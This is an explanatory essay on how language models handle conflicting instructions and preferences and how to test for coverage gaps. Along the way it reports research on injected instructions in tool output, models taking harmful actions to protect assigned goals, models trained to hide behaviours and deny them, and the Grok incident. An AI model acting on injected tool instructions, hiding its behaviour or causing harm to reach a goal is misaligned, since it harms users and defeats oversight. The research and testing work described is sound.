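A model that can follow either of two opposed preferences may still receive both in the same conversation. The email about the broken boiler can illustrate the four forms such conflicts take. The tenant may want the email to be both short and thorough, though more of one means less of the other. The letting agency that runs the model may require formal English in the system message while the tenant asks for slang. The tenant may ask for an insulting email, which goes against habits the model learned in training. Or the tenant may ask for something impossible, such as an email with exactly five sentences and at least ten.

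Numerical weights resolve a trade-off because they set an exchange rate between preferences. With 80% of the weight on brevity and 20% on politeness, one point of brevity is worth four points of politeness. An instruction like "short but thorough" sets no such rate, so a 60-word email and a 150-word email can both satisfy it.

A model can reasonably follow a rule for which preference takes priority, look for a compromise, ask the user, or explain that no answer can satisfy the request. The best choice depends on the conflict and on whether the user is available. A medium-length email is a sensible response to "short but thorough", but if a request sets a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 300, a 150-word email breaks both limits. A chat user can answer a question in a few seconds, while an agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask.

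### What published specifications prescribe

Some developers publish a model specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) quotes a rule from OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec that gives the developer's message precedence when it conflicts with the user's. Other OpenAI work from 2024 proposed a longer ranking, the instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages, which outrank the output of tools such as web searches.

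A ranking of sources doesn't help when two principles within the specification conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such cases on a large scale. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

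Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A judge model rated, on a scale from 0 to 6, how far each answer favoured or opposed each value. The spread of these ratings measured disagreement. In more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

Zhang and colleagues then had three judge models check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. All five models failed the check in 0.7% of the scenarios where they largely agreed and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If a specification is clear, at least one of five very different answers should comply with it, so a failure by all five suggests that the specification's principles contradict each other. The researchers found direct contradictions when they read through examples.

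The judges agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, so some of these failures may come from a strict reading by two of the three. Zhang and colleagues treat this disagreement as further evidence that the wording is ambiguous. When the specification left the choice open, Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI and Grok models efficiency. If a user states no priority, the one the model applies therefore depends on which company developed it.

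### Instructions from different sources

Conflicts between sources are easier to test because the ranking of the sources determines the right answer. Geng and colleagues took 100 tasks and added pairs of incompatible constraints, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. They put one constraint in the system message and the other in the user message. Six older models, including GPT-4o, obeyed a single constraint 75% to 91% of the time. When two constraints conflicted, their average rates of obeying the system message ranged from 10% to 46%.

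Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message helped, but the best result was only 64%. GPT-4o did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-4o mini, although it was better at following single constraints. The models favoured some constraints over others regardless of which message contained them.

The strongest recent models do far better on a newer test. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, the user asked for something the system message forbade. In others, the model used a tool to read an email, file or web page containing an instruction the user had not given. The table shows how often some models upheld the higher-ranked instruction.

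| Model | System over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones. A refusal often passes here because it breaks no prohibition, whereas the older test required models to produce text that met the constraint.

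The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of instruction. Models resisted 94% of the time when tool output contained an instruction to close other customers' support tickets, but only 46% of the time when the instruction was to reply in another language. A model that had learned the general rule that tool output carries no authority should resist both. Many models seem instead to have learned to resist instructions that look dangerous, which leaves the user's preferences about language and format poorly protected.

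Unlike a user's message, a system message comes first, has a special role in the chat format, and usually reads like a policy. To separate these differences, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the text of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached the model. Their 1,080 scenarios include choices such as how to capitalize the field names in a file. They ran 14 open models, with written reasoning on and off where possible, for a total of 26 configurations.

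Which line a model followed depended heavily on position. When two conflicting lines shared one message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line followed the first. When the lines were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. The Qwen 3 models followed a policy at the start of the system message in only 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later lines, and the Qwen 3.5 models did so in 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to respect the hierarchy, followed the policy in 63% and 76%.

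In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed a policy over a conflicting preference less often when the policy was in the system message than when the same text was in a labeled user message. The difference was 6 to 49 percentage points across all configurations. The system role itself may not be the cause, because these chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system message, next to the policy.

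Models don't always favor the first line in a message. ConInstruct (He et al.), which tested contradictory requests, found that models were more likely to follow a constraint if it came later in the message. It used longer requests and mostly different models. Either way, the outcome depends on an order that users probably don't intend as a ranking.

Real agents can receive more than two conflicting instructions, so Laddha and colleagues also examined whether results from pairs predict larger conflicts. This is a form of recombination. Under a standard assumption called Luce's choice axiom, each source i has a strength sᵢ, and

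P(i wins) = sᵢ / (sum of the strengths of all competing sources).

If a model follows a policy over the user two times in three, and the user over a tool two times in three, the strengths of the policy, user and tool are in the ratio 4:2:1. The model should then follow the policy in 4/7, or 57%, of three-way conflicts. Adding such strengths to a forecast based on position improved it for 10 of 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations and both gpt-oss models, but for only 3 of 10 Qwen 3 configurations. Including whether each line came before or after the task improved the forecast for all 26. A developer who has tested every pair of sources therefore still needs to test them together.

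Stating the ranking explicitly helps some models follow it. When each instruction carried a priority number, the largest Qwen 3.5 model followed the ranking in 76% of the replies that obeyed at least one instruction, and in 95% when it wrote out its reasoning. But no model reliably followed even a two-level ranking when replies that obeyed neither instruction counted as failures.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user when the user and the system message conflicted, and that its activations predicted which one it would follow. In a test with four conflicts, adjusting those activations raised obedience to the system message from 13% to 53%.

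*IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that language models that judge other models' answers often prefer one that follows the user and violates the system prompt, which should take precedence. On examples from a benchmark with many such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who uses their verdicts as a training signal could teach a model to follow the user over the system prompt.

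### Requests that go against trained defaults

Many requests that conflict with a model's trained values are not dangerous. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied ordinary requests that called for a slightly wrong tone or emphasis, such as a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Each of the 100 requests had a mild version and one that pressed explicitly for the questionable framing. Six models answered both versions, and the other five models classified each answer by vote.

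| Model | Complied with mild version | Asked a question about mild version | Refused pressed version but offered an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35% | 60% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 5% | 89% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 96% | 2% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 4% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 42% | 12% |

Raising a numerical preference weight should produce more of what the user wants. But GPT-5 complied with almost all the mild requests and refused most of the emphatic ones. The explicit wording may have made the conflict with its values easier to detect. When the model refuses and offers an alternative, the user at least knows what happened, although some users will have had a good reason for the tone they wanted.

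The clarifying questions don't always mean that a model detected a conflict of values, since some of the requests were just vague. Jalal-Kamali found that the activations of a much smaller Llama model could partly predict which requests would make the 70-billion-parameter model ask a question, even though the smaller model had written none of the answers.

In another part of the study, users told the models to leave concerns about values out of their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 objected or refused in 25% of cases and GPT-5 in 21%, while the other four almost never did. DeepSeek-R1, the only model with visible reasoning, raised the concern in its reasoning in 83 of 100 cases and set it aside every time. Someone who read only the final answer would not know that the model had identified a problem, though setting the concern aside can be defended as doing what the user asked.

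A more serious conflict arises when a model can achieve its assigned goal only by causing harm. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 such conflicts. They tested one older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. First they asked it which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and turned its answers into a scale for each. They then predicted its choices with the formula

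preference for harm = a + b × importance of goal − c × severity of harm.

The researchers estimated the constants a, b and c from some of the conflicts. The formula then explained 56% of the variation in the rest, and 54% when they withheld every conflict that involved a particular goal. So although the prompt didn't say how to weigh goals against harms, the model weighed them fairly consistently, including in new pairings. Much of the remaining variation came from individual goals and harms that were badly placed on the two scales.

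The model's choices also depended on how it had to answer. In 94 of the conflicts, retold as short fictional scenarios, the model gave the harmful option an average probability of 38% when it picked between two labels. It chose the harmful option in 48% of cases when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 74% when it had to select a tool. A test that uses only multiple-choice questions could therefore badly underestimate how often the model acts harmfully.

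In a simulated mailbox, the harmful rate was 45% when the prompt spelled out the choice, 25% when the model had to infer it, and 3% when it also had to find the relevant messages. The last figure looks reassuring, but

harmful rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful.

In 84% of those runs, the model neither took the harmful action nor declined it. It took the harmful action in roughly a sixth of the remaining runs. The harm rate was low mostly because the model usually failed to reach the conflict, and a more capable agent might reach it more often.

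New instructions can also displace values in a deployed product. In July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages after xAI changed Grok's instructions but not the underlying model. On 12 July, xAI publicly blamed a few lines that told Grok to be blunt even if it offended people, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to be engaging. xAI said these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread. The update was live for about 16 hours.

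Matching a user's tone is harmless in most threads, so tests on ordinary posts would probably have found nothing wrong. It conflicted with Grok's values only when the thread was hateful. The instructions did not require Grok to abandon its values, but they also did not specify which took priority.

### Training on both sides of a conflict

Paired fine-tuning, the method that Wang and colleagues propose in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, trains one model to follow opposed preferences. Each training example has a scenario x, two opposed preferences p₊ and p₋, such as taking risks and avoiding them, and a response that suits each, y₊ and y₋. The model minimizes

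λ₊ℓ(x, p₊, y₊) + λ₋ℓ(x, p₋, y₋),

where ℓ is lower when the model gives the response a higher probability, and the two λ set the importance of each side. Every update uses both sides at once, so neither can undo what the model has just learned about the other.

The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, picked an option that suited the stated preference. The questions cover opposed attitudes to risk, competition, delayed rewards and intuition.

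| Training | One side | Opposite side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 63.5% | 55.9% |
| Imitation, one side only | 85.3% | 35.3% | 60.3% |
| Imitation, opposite side only | 33.7% | 85.6% | 59.7% |
| Imitation, both sides | 85.1% | 74.2% | 79.6% |
| Paired fine-tuning | 88.3% | 81.8% | 85.1% |

Training on one side of a preference conflict makes the model worse at the other, and most of the improvement comes from including both sides in the data. Paired fine-tuning, which updates on both sides at once, adds another 5 points here and about 2 points for Llama 3.1 8B. On a second dataset, paired fine-tuning and ordinary imitation of both sides reach the same accuracy, 96.67%, which is the highest in the paper.

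Wang and colleagues also conclude that the method generalizes better to unseen or mixed preferences. They base this on a bound that resembles the distance bounds for reinforcement learning agents:

worst loss at any preference ≤ worst loss at a trained preference + Lε + sampling error.

Here ε is the largest distance from any preference to the nearest trained one, and L is the fastest rate at which the loss for a fixed response can change with the preference. They argue that training on both ends of a conflict reduces ε by covering all the preferences between them, and reduces L by making the model's behaviour more consistent.

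The second part of this argument is doubtful, because the bound for intermediate preferences weakens as the model gets better at distinguishing the preferences on either side. A model that has learned the difference between boldness and caution gives a bold response a low loss when the user wants boldness and a high loss when the user wants caution, say 0.1 and 0.9. Then L times the distance between the two preferences must be at least 0.8, so halfway between them the upper bound on the loss is at least 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, even without sampling error.

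The proof also holds only if neighbouring preferences have the same correct responses. The training data uses the same scenarios for both sides, with different responses for each. A moderately cautious investor may want a plan that appears in neither side's examples.

The experiments do not test the claim, because they include no mixed specification such as "cautious with savings but happy to gamble small sums". A model trained on one pair of opposites did not generalize well to the other kinds of preference. Training on several pairs gave balanced results across all of them, but none of those pairs was new to the model. The evidence shows that one small model can switch between opposites included in its training.

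### Noticing a conflict and mentioning it

Models rarely mention a conflict unprompted. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the share of replies that acknowledged the contradiction between system and user instructions ranged from 0.1% for a Qwen model to 20.3% for Llama 70B. Laddha and colleagues examined replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions and found that no model flagged the conflict or hedged in more than 2.9% of them. They searched for set phrases, so they may have missed some unusual wordings.

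A model that acknowledges a conflict may still resolve it incorrectly. When Llama 70B pointed out the contradiction, it obeyed the system message only 31% of the time. Not mentioning a conflict can be acceptable if a clear rule of precedence applies, since a company may not want its assistant to discuss the instructions behind every answer. It is much harder to defend when the request is impossible, because the user will believe that the answer meets all the requirements.

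He and colleagues tested whether models fail to flag impossible requests because they don't detect the conflict. They wrote 100 requests for things like emails, plans and stories, each with six types of constraint, and added constraints that contradicted the originals. Human annotators removed unclear cases, such as "150 to 200 words" combined with "brief". The researchers then asked each model whether a request contained a conflict, and scored the answers by F1. A model that always answered yes would score about 66.

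DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3 and GPT-4o 84.9. Yet DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mostly answered requests with conflicting preferences without mentioning the conflict. So did Qwen2.5-32B, although it recognized nearly every request with three or more conflicts when asked. These models can often detect a contradiction, but when the task is to write an email, they don't check for one or don't report it.

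Claude models flagged problems more often when requests contained more conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned a problem in 32% of requests with one or two conflicts and 64% of those with five or six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification in 36% of requests with one or two conflicts, and in another 9% it explained the conflict and resolved it without asking.

Instructing models to look for conflicts and ask about them makes them ask far more often, but it also produces false alarms. With such a prompt, GPT-4o asked for clarification in 96% of requests with one conflict, up from 1%, but also in 40% of requests with none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked in 82% of requests with one conflict and 28% of those with none. If one request in twenty contained a contradiction, only about 11% of GPT-4o's questions would be justified, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

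## How to find coverage gaps and silent failures

Suppose a developer tests a model on 300 randomly drawn preference specifications and finds no failures. If the model failed on a share p of all specifications, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p reaches about 1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

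The model could satisfy that bound and still always fail in a small region of preference space. If the region covers 0.1% of that space, all 300 tests miss it with probability 0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.74. It takes 2,995 random tests to have a 95% chance of hitting the region at least once.

Rare combinations are harder still to find in a sample of real requests. If one user in fifty wants Spanish and one in fifty, independently, sets a word limit, only 0.04% of requests combine the two. A sample of 300 requests has an 89% chance of containing none of these. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem in their rewriting test by giving rare and common goals equal weight.

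Evenly spaced preference weights can produce very unevenly spaced behaviour, as Lee and colleagues note, so they are not a complete solution. In the earlier example with three email styles, the tactful style is best at every brevity weight from 0.3 to 0.7, so tests at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would all examine the same style.

### Covering every pair of settings

Many specifications combine separate settings, such as a language, a tone and a word limit. Twenty yes-or-no settings give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, which is too many to test. A covering array is a much shorter list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two settings. Stronger versions do the same for any three or more settings.

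Choi, Kim and Oh (2011), in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays*, give the exact limit for pairs of yes-or-no settings. With m tests, the largest number of settings is

C(m − 1, ⌊m/2⌋ − 1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and ⌊m/2⌋ is m/2 rounded down. Seven tests can cover 15 settings and eight can cover 35, so eight are enough for 20.

The eight tests are easy to construct. Every setting is on in the first test. Each setting is also on in three of the other seven tests, and no two settings have the same three. Any two settings are then both on in the first test, and each is on without the other in at least one later test. Both are off in at least one test, because together they are on in at most six of the last seven. Eight random tests would miss about 76 of the 760 pairs of values.

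The argument for testing pairs comes from ordinary software. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, one or two settings cause most software failures, and progressively fewer failures depend on three or more. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) cites research in which testing all pairs would have detected 70% of faults, testing all triples 90%, and testing all six-way combinations every fault in the systems examined. These figures may not carry over to language models, whose failures can also depend on wording.

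Pairwise tests can miss any failure that requires a combination of three settings. Choi and colleagues' results imply that covering every triple of 20 settings takes between 16 and 18 tests. A short covering array will almost certainly also miss a failure region that covers 0.1% of this space, because a region that small corresponds to a combination of about ten settings (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

If there are only a few settings, a tester can try every combination. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes a test of six writing styles, five kinds of persuasion and 14 safety categories, with 15 prompts for each of the 420 combinations. Covering every pair of options from different settings would have taken only 84 combinations. But 15 clean results for one combination are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%, so a tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more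 combinations and more prompts for each.

An array covers only the settings that the tester remembered to list. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and Konstantinou, 2026) addresses a similar problem for programs that a language model writes from a description. It uses the model's attention to measure how well a set of tests exercises the requirements in the prompt. Generating tests with this measure uncovered over 30% more faults than using traditional code coverage. A simpler version for a long system message is to check that every sentence has at least one test that would fail if the model ignored that sentence.

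### Changing or removing the specification

A model can give a good answer without using the preference specification. To check whether it used the specification, a tester keeps the request fixed and generates answers with the original specification, a different one, and none.

| Original compared with none | Original compared with different | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The model ignores the specification |
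| Different | Same | The model reacts to having a specification, but not to its content |
| Same | Different | The model's default already fits the original specification |
| Different | Different | The content affects the answer, though perhaps in the wrong way |

Because answers vary by chance, the tester should also run the original specification twice and count only differences larger than those between the two runs. In the robot experiments in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, repeating an identical test changed the success rate by 0.8 percentage points for one controller and 2.0 for another.

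Rewording the instruction cut OpenVLA's success by 38 points on one group of tasks. The improved controller, OpenVLA-OFT, lost 10.4 points, and only on the group of tasks where it needed the instruction. Training OpenVLA on reworded instructions removed the loss, and a test with wrong instructions confirmed that the controller still relied on the instruction.

These comparisons establish only that the specification influences the answer. A model that wrote longer emails when users asked for shorter ones would pass.

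### Relations that must hold between answers

The right response for a given preference is often hard to specify, so metamorphic testing checks an expected relation between two responses, which is easier to specify. A tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give an example in which GPT-4 had to decide whether one statement followed from another. It answered that there was no clear relation, but when given a paraphrase, it answered that the statement did follow. The tester could tell that at least one answer was wrong without knowing the correct one.

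Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, in about 560,000 tests. On average, 18% of the tests violated the relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that the rate reached 80% for some relations. When Cho and colleagues checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the text the model had to process, so their rates don't show how often models mishandle a changed preference.

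For preference specifications, the simplest relation is that paraphrases should produce equivalent answers, but it is hard to ensure that a paraphrase means the same thing. In the robot study, one author judged that 78 of 240 paraphrases changed the task, although a language model had approved them all. Dong and colleagues gave their checking model the code that would score the answers and told it to reject anything doubtful. The model caught 898 of the 900 deliberately flawed prompts on which they had refined it.

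Raising the weight on an objective should never lower its average score, provided that, with three or more objectives, the other weights keep their proportions. This follows from the earlier results on weighted sums. If the raised objective's score fell, the other objectives would have to gain enough to make up for it. But then the same change would have been even more worthwhile before, when the others had more weight. If the proportions change, the score can legitimately fall. For example, an email weighted 40% toward brevity and 60% toward legal precision may well be longer than one weighted 30% toward brevity and 70% toward politeness, because legal detail takes up space.

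A tester has to check this relation on average scores. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the tester generates 100 answers at each weight, a difference of less than about 0.28 between the averages could easily be due to chance.

Word limits provide an even clearer relation because any answer of at most 600 words also meets a limit of 610, so a looser limit should never be harder to satisfy. Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, with limits from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, and found that raising the limit from 600 to 610 could make many test cases fail.

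Irrelevant additions to a prompt should leave its stated preferences unchanged. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, a request for a blog post of at least 400 words also asks for a blank line between paragraphs, and the test still checks only the word count. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes a more targeted version that adds distracting words, or removes or weakens the word that most influenced the model's answer. Removing words requires care when testing preferences, because the most influential word in "Keep it short" is probably "short", and removing it should change the answer.

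A model that ignores the specification satisfies every relation in this group, apart from chance variation. The tests therefore need at least one relation that requires the output to change, such as one requiring a shorter email when the weight on brevity rises from 0 to 100%. Even when a violation isn't due to chance, it doesn't reveal its cause. *From Untestable to Testable* contrasts this with ordinary software, where a failing test points to a particular place in the code.

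### Searching for the worst-served preference

A tester can use the results so far to decide what to test next, instead of choosing all the tests in advance. A simple search scores the model on a varied set of specifications, keeps the ones with the worst scores, changes one or two settings in each, and repeats. MAESTRO's adversary does something similar during training when it shifts towards preference weights on which the model performs poorly.

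*STELLAR* (2026) uses search to test finished products built on language models. It describes each test by its content, its style and any disturbances, such as missing or misspelled words. In a test of a conversational assistant, one content feature is the type of venue the user wants. A scoring function guides the search, and a separate check determines whether an answer counts as a failure.

Search can only explore the features the tester has defined, and it may get stuck near the first failures it finds. Scoring mistakes also misdirect it. If a judge model wrongly gives low marks to Spanish emails, a search for low marks will concentrate on Spanish emails.

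Chance can also make a model look weak on some specifications. Suppose a model serves 100 specifications equally well, with a true score of 5 for each, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest measured score will be about 3.7, which looks like a serious weakness. The tester should therefore generate and score new answers for the worst specification before reporting a failure. The tester should also compare the new score with the best score a separately trained model can achieve on that specification, since some preferences are hard for any model to serve.

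### Checking the judge

An independent judge can reveal that a model has learned the quirks of its training scorer, as Rewards-in-Context apparently had, but the judge needs testing too.

For *Bloom*, an automated testing tool, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score them. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores, so the judges were less reliable on the borderline cases that matter for a request like "slightly more formal". Gupta and colleagues had also used the Claude models' mistakes to refine their instructions to the judges, which probably favoured those models.

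They then had judges score the same transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. Repeated scoring reveals an inconsistent judge, but it doesn't catch one that makes the same mistake every time.

A second judge helps only if it misses different failures from the first. If two judges each miss 20% of failures independently, both will miss only 4%. Two language models may well share a bias, such as favoring long answers, so people should judge some of the answers. Another useful check is to show a judge two emails and the two specifications used to generate them, and ask it to match them. If the judge is right only half the time, the model that wrote the emails is probably not following the difference between the specifications.

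### Flagging unfamiliar specifications

A deployed assistant will receive specifications that nobody thought to test. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify inputs that differ from the training data, so that a system can warn the user or decline to answer. *AP-OOD* (2026) reports better detection for summarization and translation.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes two simpler methods. The first converts texts into lists of numbers and measures cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists. A specification far from all the training specifications gets a flag. The second compares the probability of the text under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original one:

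log P(text | fine-tuned model) − log P(text | original model).

Fine-tuning makes text that resembles the training examples more probable, so a low log-probability under the fine-tuned model suggests that the text is unfamiliar. Length and rare words lower the log-probability under both the fine-tuned and original models, so subtracting the original model's value removes much of their effect.

It is hard to tell what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the web. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary blurry, and *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that training data are often secret and too large to analyse. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on simple stories without typing errors, then adding errors that were certain to be new to it. Unfamiliar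 specifications are easier to identify in preference training, because the developer has the complete list of those used.

However, a specification can be worded much like the training data but mean something very different. "Always mention the rent" and "Never mention the rent" differ by one word but call for opposite emails. A contradiction between two familiar preferences may also look familiar. Before relying on such a detector, a developer should check whether the model fails more often on the specifications it flags than on others.

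### Automated auditing agents

Auditing agents can hold long conversations and adapt their questions to the answers. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025 and later handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. In Petri, an auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* includes more than 170 starting scenarios. Petri is meant for exploring, while Bloom measures one behaviour in depth by working out what the behaviour involves, inventing scenarios, running them, and judging the results.

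The best evidence on how much such agents find comes from models with known faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only use ordinary chat, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

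Three further techniques, such as writing the start of the target's answer for it, made almost no difference when the agent used them directly. When another model generated a varied set of prompts for the same techniques, the success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%, so the variety of prompts mattered more than the techniques. Adding summaries of Petri conversations gave a success rate of only 30.9%, partly because Petri's default scenarios covered a narrow range, mostly high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. The summaries did help the agent find one behaviour, deferring to the user, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17.

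These rates do not translate directly to failures in following preferences. A model that misreads a 75% weight is not trained to hide it, which should make the failure easier to find, but a slightly wrong trade-off stands out less than a secret loyalty. Allowing ten guesses also means the score doesn't penalize false alarms, which would take up a developer's time in practice.

The model that generates the scenarios can also introduce coverage gaps. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political test questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. Bloom can produce 50 tests by generating ten scenarios and four variations of each, but 50 clean results from such tests are weaker evidence than 50 from unrelated tests.

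Models may also behave differently if they recognize a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make scenarios more realistic, and version 3.0 can run them with a product's real system prompt and surrounding software. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger measured how hard it was to tell audits from real use (*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, 2026). Supplying real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the audits' realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' cheating rate did not change significantly, so the artificial setting apparently did not distort the main result in this case.

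*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to find hidden behaviours without searching through prompts. Training a limited set of the model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can make these behaviours appear without the context that normally triggers them. The method worked in controlled settings, but it requires access to the model's parameters, and the paper leaves comparison with other auditing methods to future work.

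### How summary scores hide failures

Even thorough tests are of little use if the summary of the results hides the failures. Lee and colleagues' results for summaries of Reddit posts illustrate this. Each score is a weighted sum of summary quality and faithfulness, and the results cover eleven preference weights.

| Method | Average score | Lowest score | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
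| Panacea | 0.670 | −0.618 | 3.139 |
| Bone Soups | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.256 |
| MAESTRO | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.324 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 |

Panacea has the best average but the worst result for any single preference. A failure on a rare preference would be even easier to overlook. If a model scores 0.9 everywhere except in a region covering 0.1% of preference space, where it scores 0, its average is still 0.899.

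The gap between the highest and lowest scores can mislead in the other direction. Rewards-in-Context has the smallest gap here, but its average score is half of Panacea's. In the example with three email styles, a model that ignores the preference and always writes the tactful email has a gap of 0, which looks better than the 0.3 gap of a model that picks the best style at every weight.

Orthogonality, the rewriting test's measure of side effects, has a similar weakness because it rewards copying passages unchanged. Suppose a model copies half the passages and has an orthogonality of 0.7 on the rest. If copies count as 0, its average is 0.35, so its side effects appear half as large only because it didn't rewrite half the passages. Reporting the share of copied passages and the amount of requested change alongside the average would reveal this.

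### A worked audit

Suppose a housing charity runs an assistant that writes letters for tenants. Its form has ten boxes: Spanish, a formal style, a 150-word limit, a bulleted list, a legal citation, a deadline, a friendly tone, plain words, a mention of earlier complaints, and a letter from a group. Users can also move a slider between brevity and politeness and type other preferences into a text field.

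The tester starts with the form, then reads the system message and users' complaints to find preferences the form leaves out. Each attribute needs its own check. A program can count words, but a Spanish speaker has to check formality in Spanish, because the language has a formal and an informal word for "you" (*usted* and *tú*).

The ten boxes allow 1,024 combinations. By the earlier formula, six tests can cover every pair of values:

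| Test | Boxes ticked |
|---|---|
| 1 | All ten |
| 2 | Spanish, formal, word limit, list |
| 3 | Spanish, legal citation, deadline, friendly |
| 4 | Formal, legal citation, plain words, earlier complaints |
| 5 | Word limit, deadline, plain words, group |
| 6 | List, friendly, earlier complaints, group |

The tester then changes one box at a time in each test, which adds 60 combinations. Each new combination differs from an original one in a single box, so comparing their letters shows whether the assistant responds to that box. The additions also cover every three-way combination, because any two of the three values already appear together in an original test, and changing one box supplies the third if necessary. An empty form serves as a baseline and brings the total to 67 combinations. The assistant writes ten letters for each, about problems such as damp or an unreturned deposit, or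 670 in all.

Suppose long formal letters in Spanish often begin with *usted* and slip into *tú* halfway through. The six original tests cannot reveal this, because both tests that combine Spanish with formality also have the word limit. Four of the additional combinations have Spanish and formality without the limit. If 22 of their 40 letters contain the slip, it affects more than half of long formal letters in Spanish but only 3.3% of all the letters. An overall success rate of almost 97% would hide it. A judge that gives high marks for the formal opening might hide it too, and a charity worker who can't read Spanish would not notice it. The tester generates 50 new letters of this kind to confirm the failure.

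The tester leaves the form empty, generates 100 letters at each of five slider positions, and checks that the average length never increases as the weight on brevity rises. The tester then tries paraphrased requests, and a person checks that each one keeps its original meaning.

The text field has no list of possible values, so the tester takes 500 recent entries and measures how far each is from the specifications used in training. People then read the letters for the 30 nearest and the 30 farthest entries. If the two groups fail equally often, distance is not a useful warning here. An auditing agent looks for failures in longer conversations, using the charity's real system message. It might mention that the landlord is an old friend, then ask for the letter five messages later.

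The audit report gives the results for each region separately and lists what remains untested, including 957 of the 1,024 combinations of boxes. One gap is a Spanish letter from a group with neither a word limit nor a friendly tone, which needs four particular settings at once. Even where all ten letters for a combination were correct, the failure rate could be as high as 26%. The tester moved the slider only with an empty form, so its effect on a formal or Spanish letter is unknown. For the text field, people read the letters for 60 entries, but the share of all possible wishes those entries represent is unknown.
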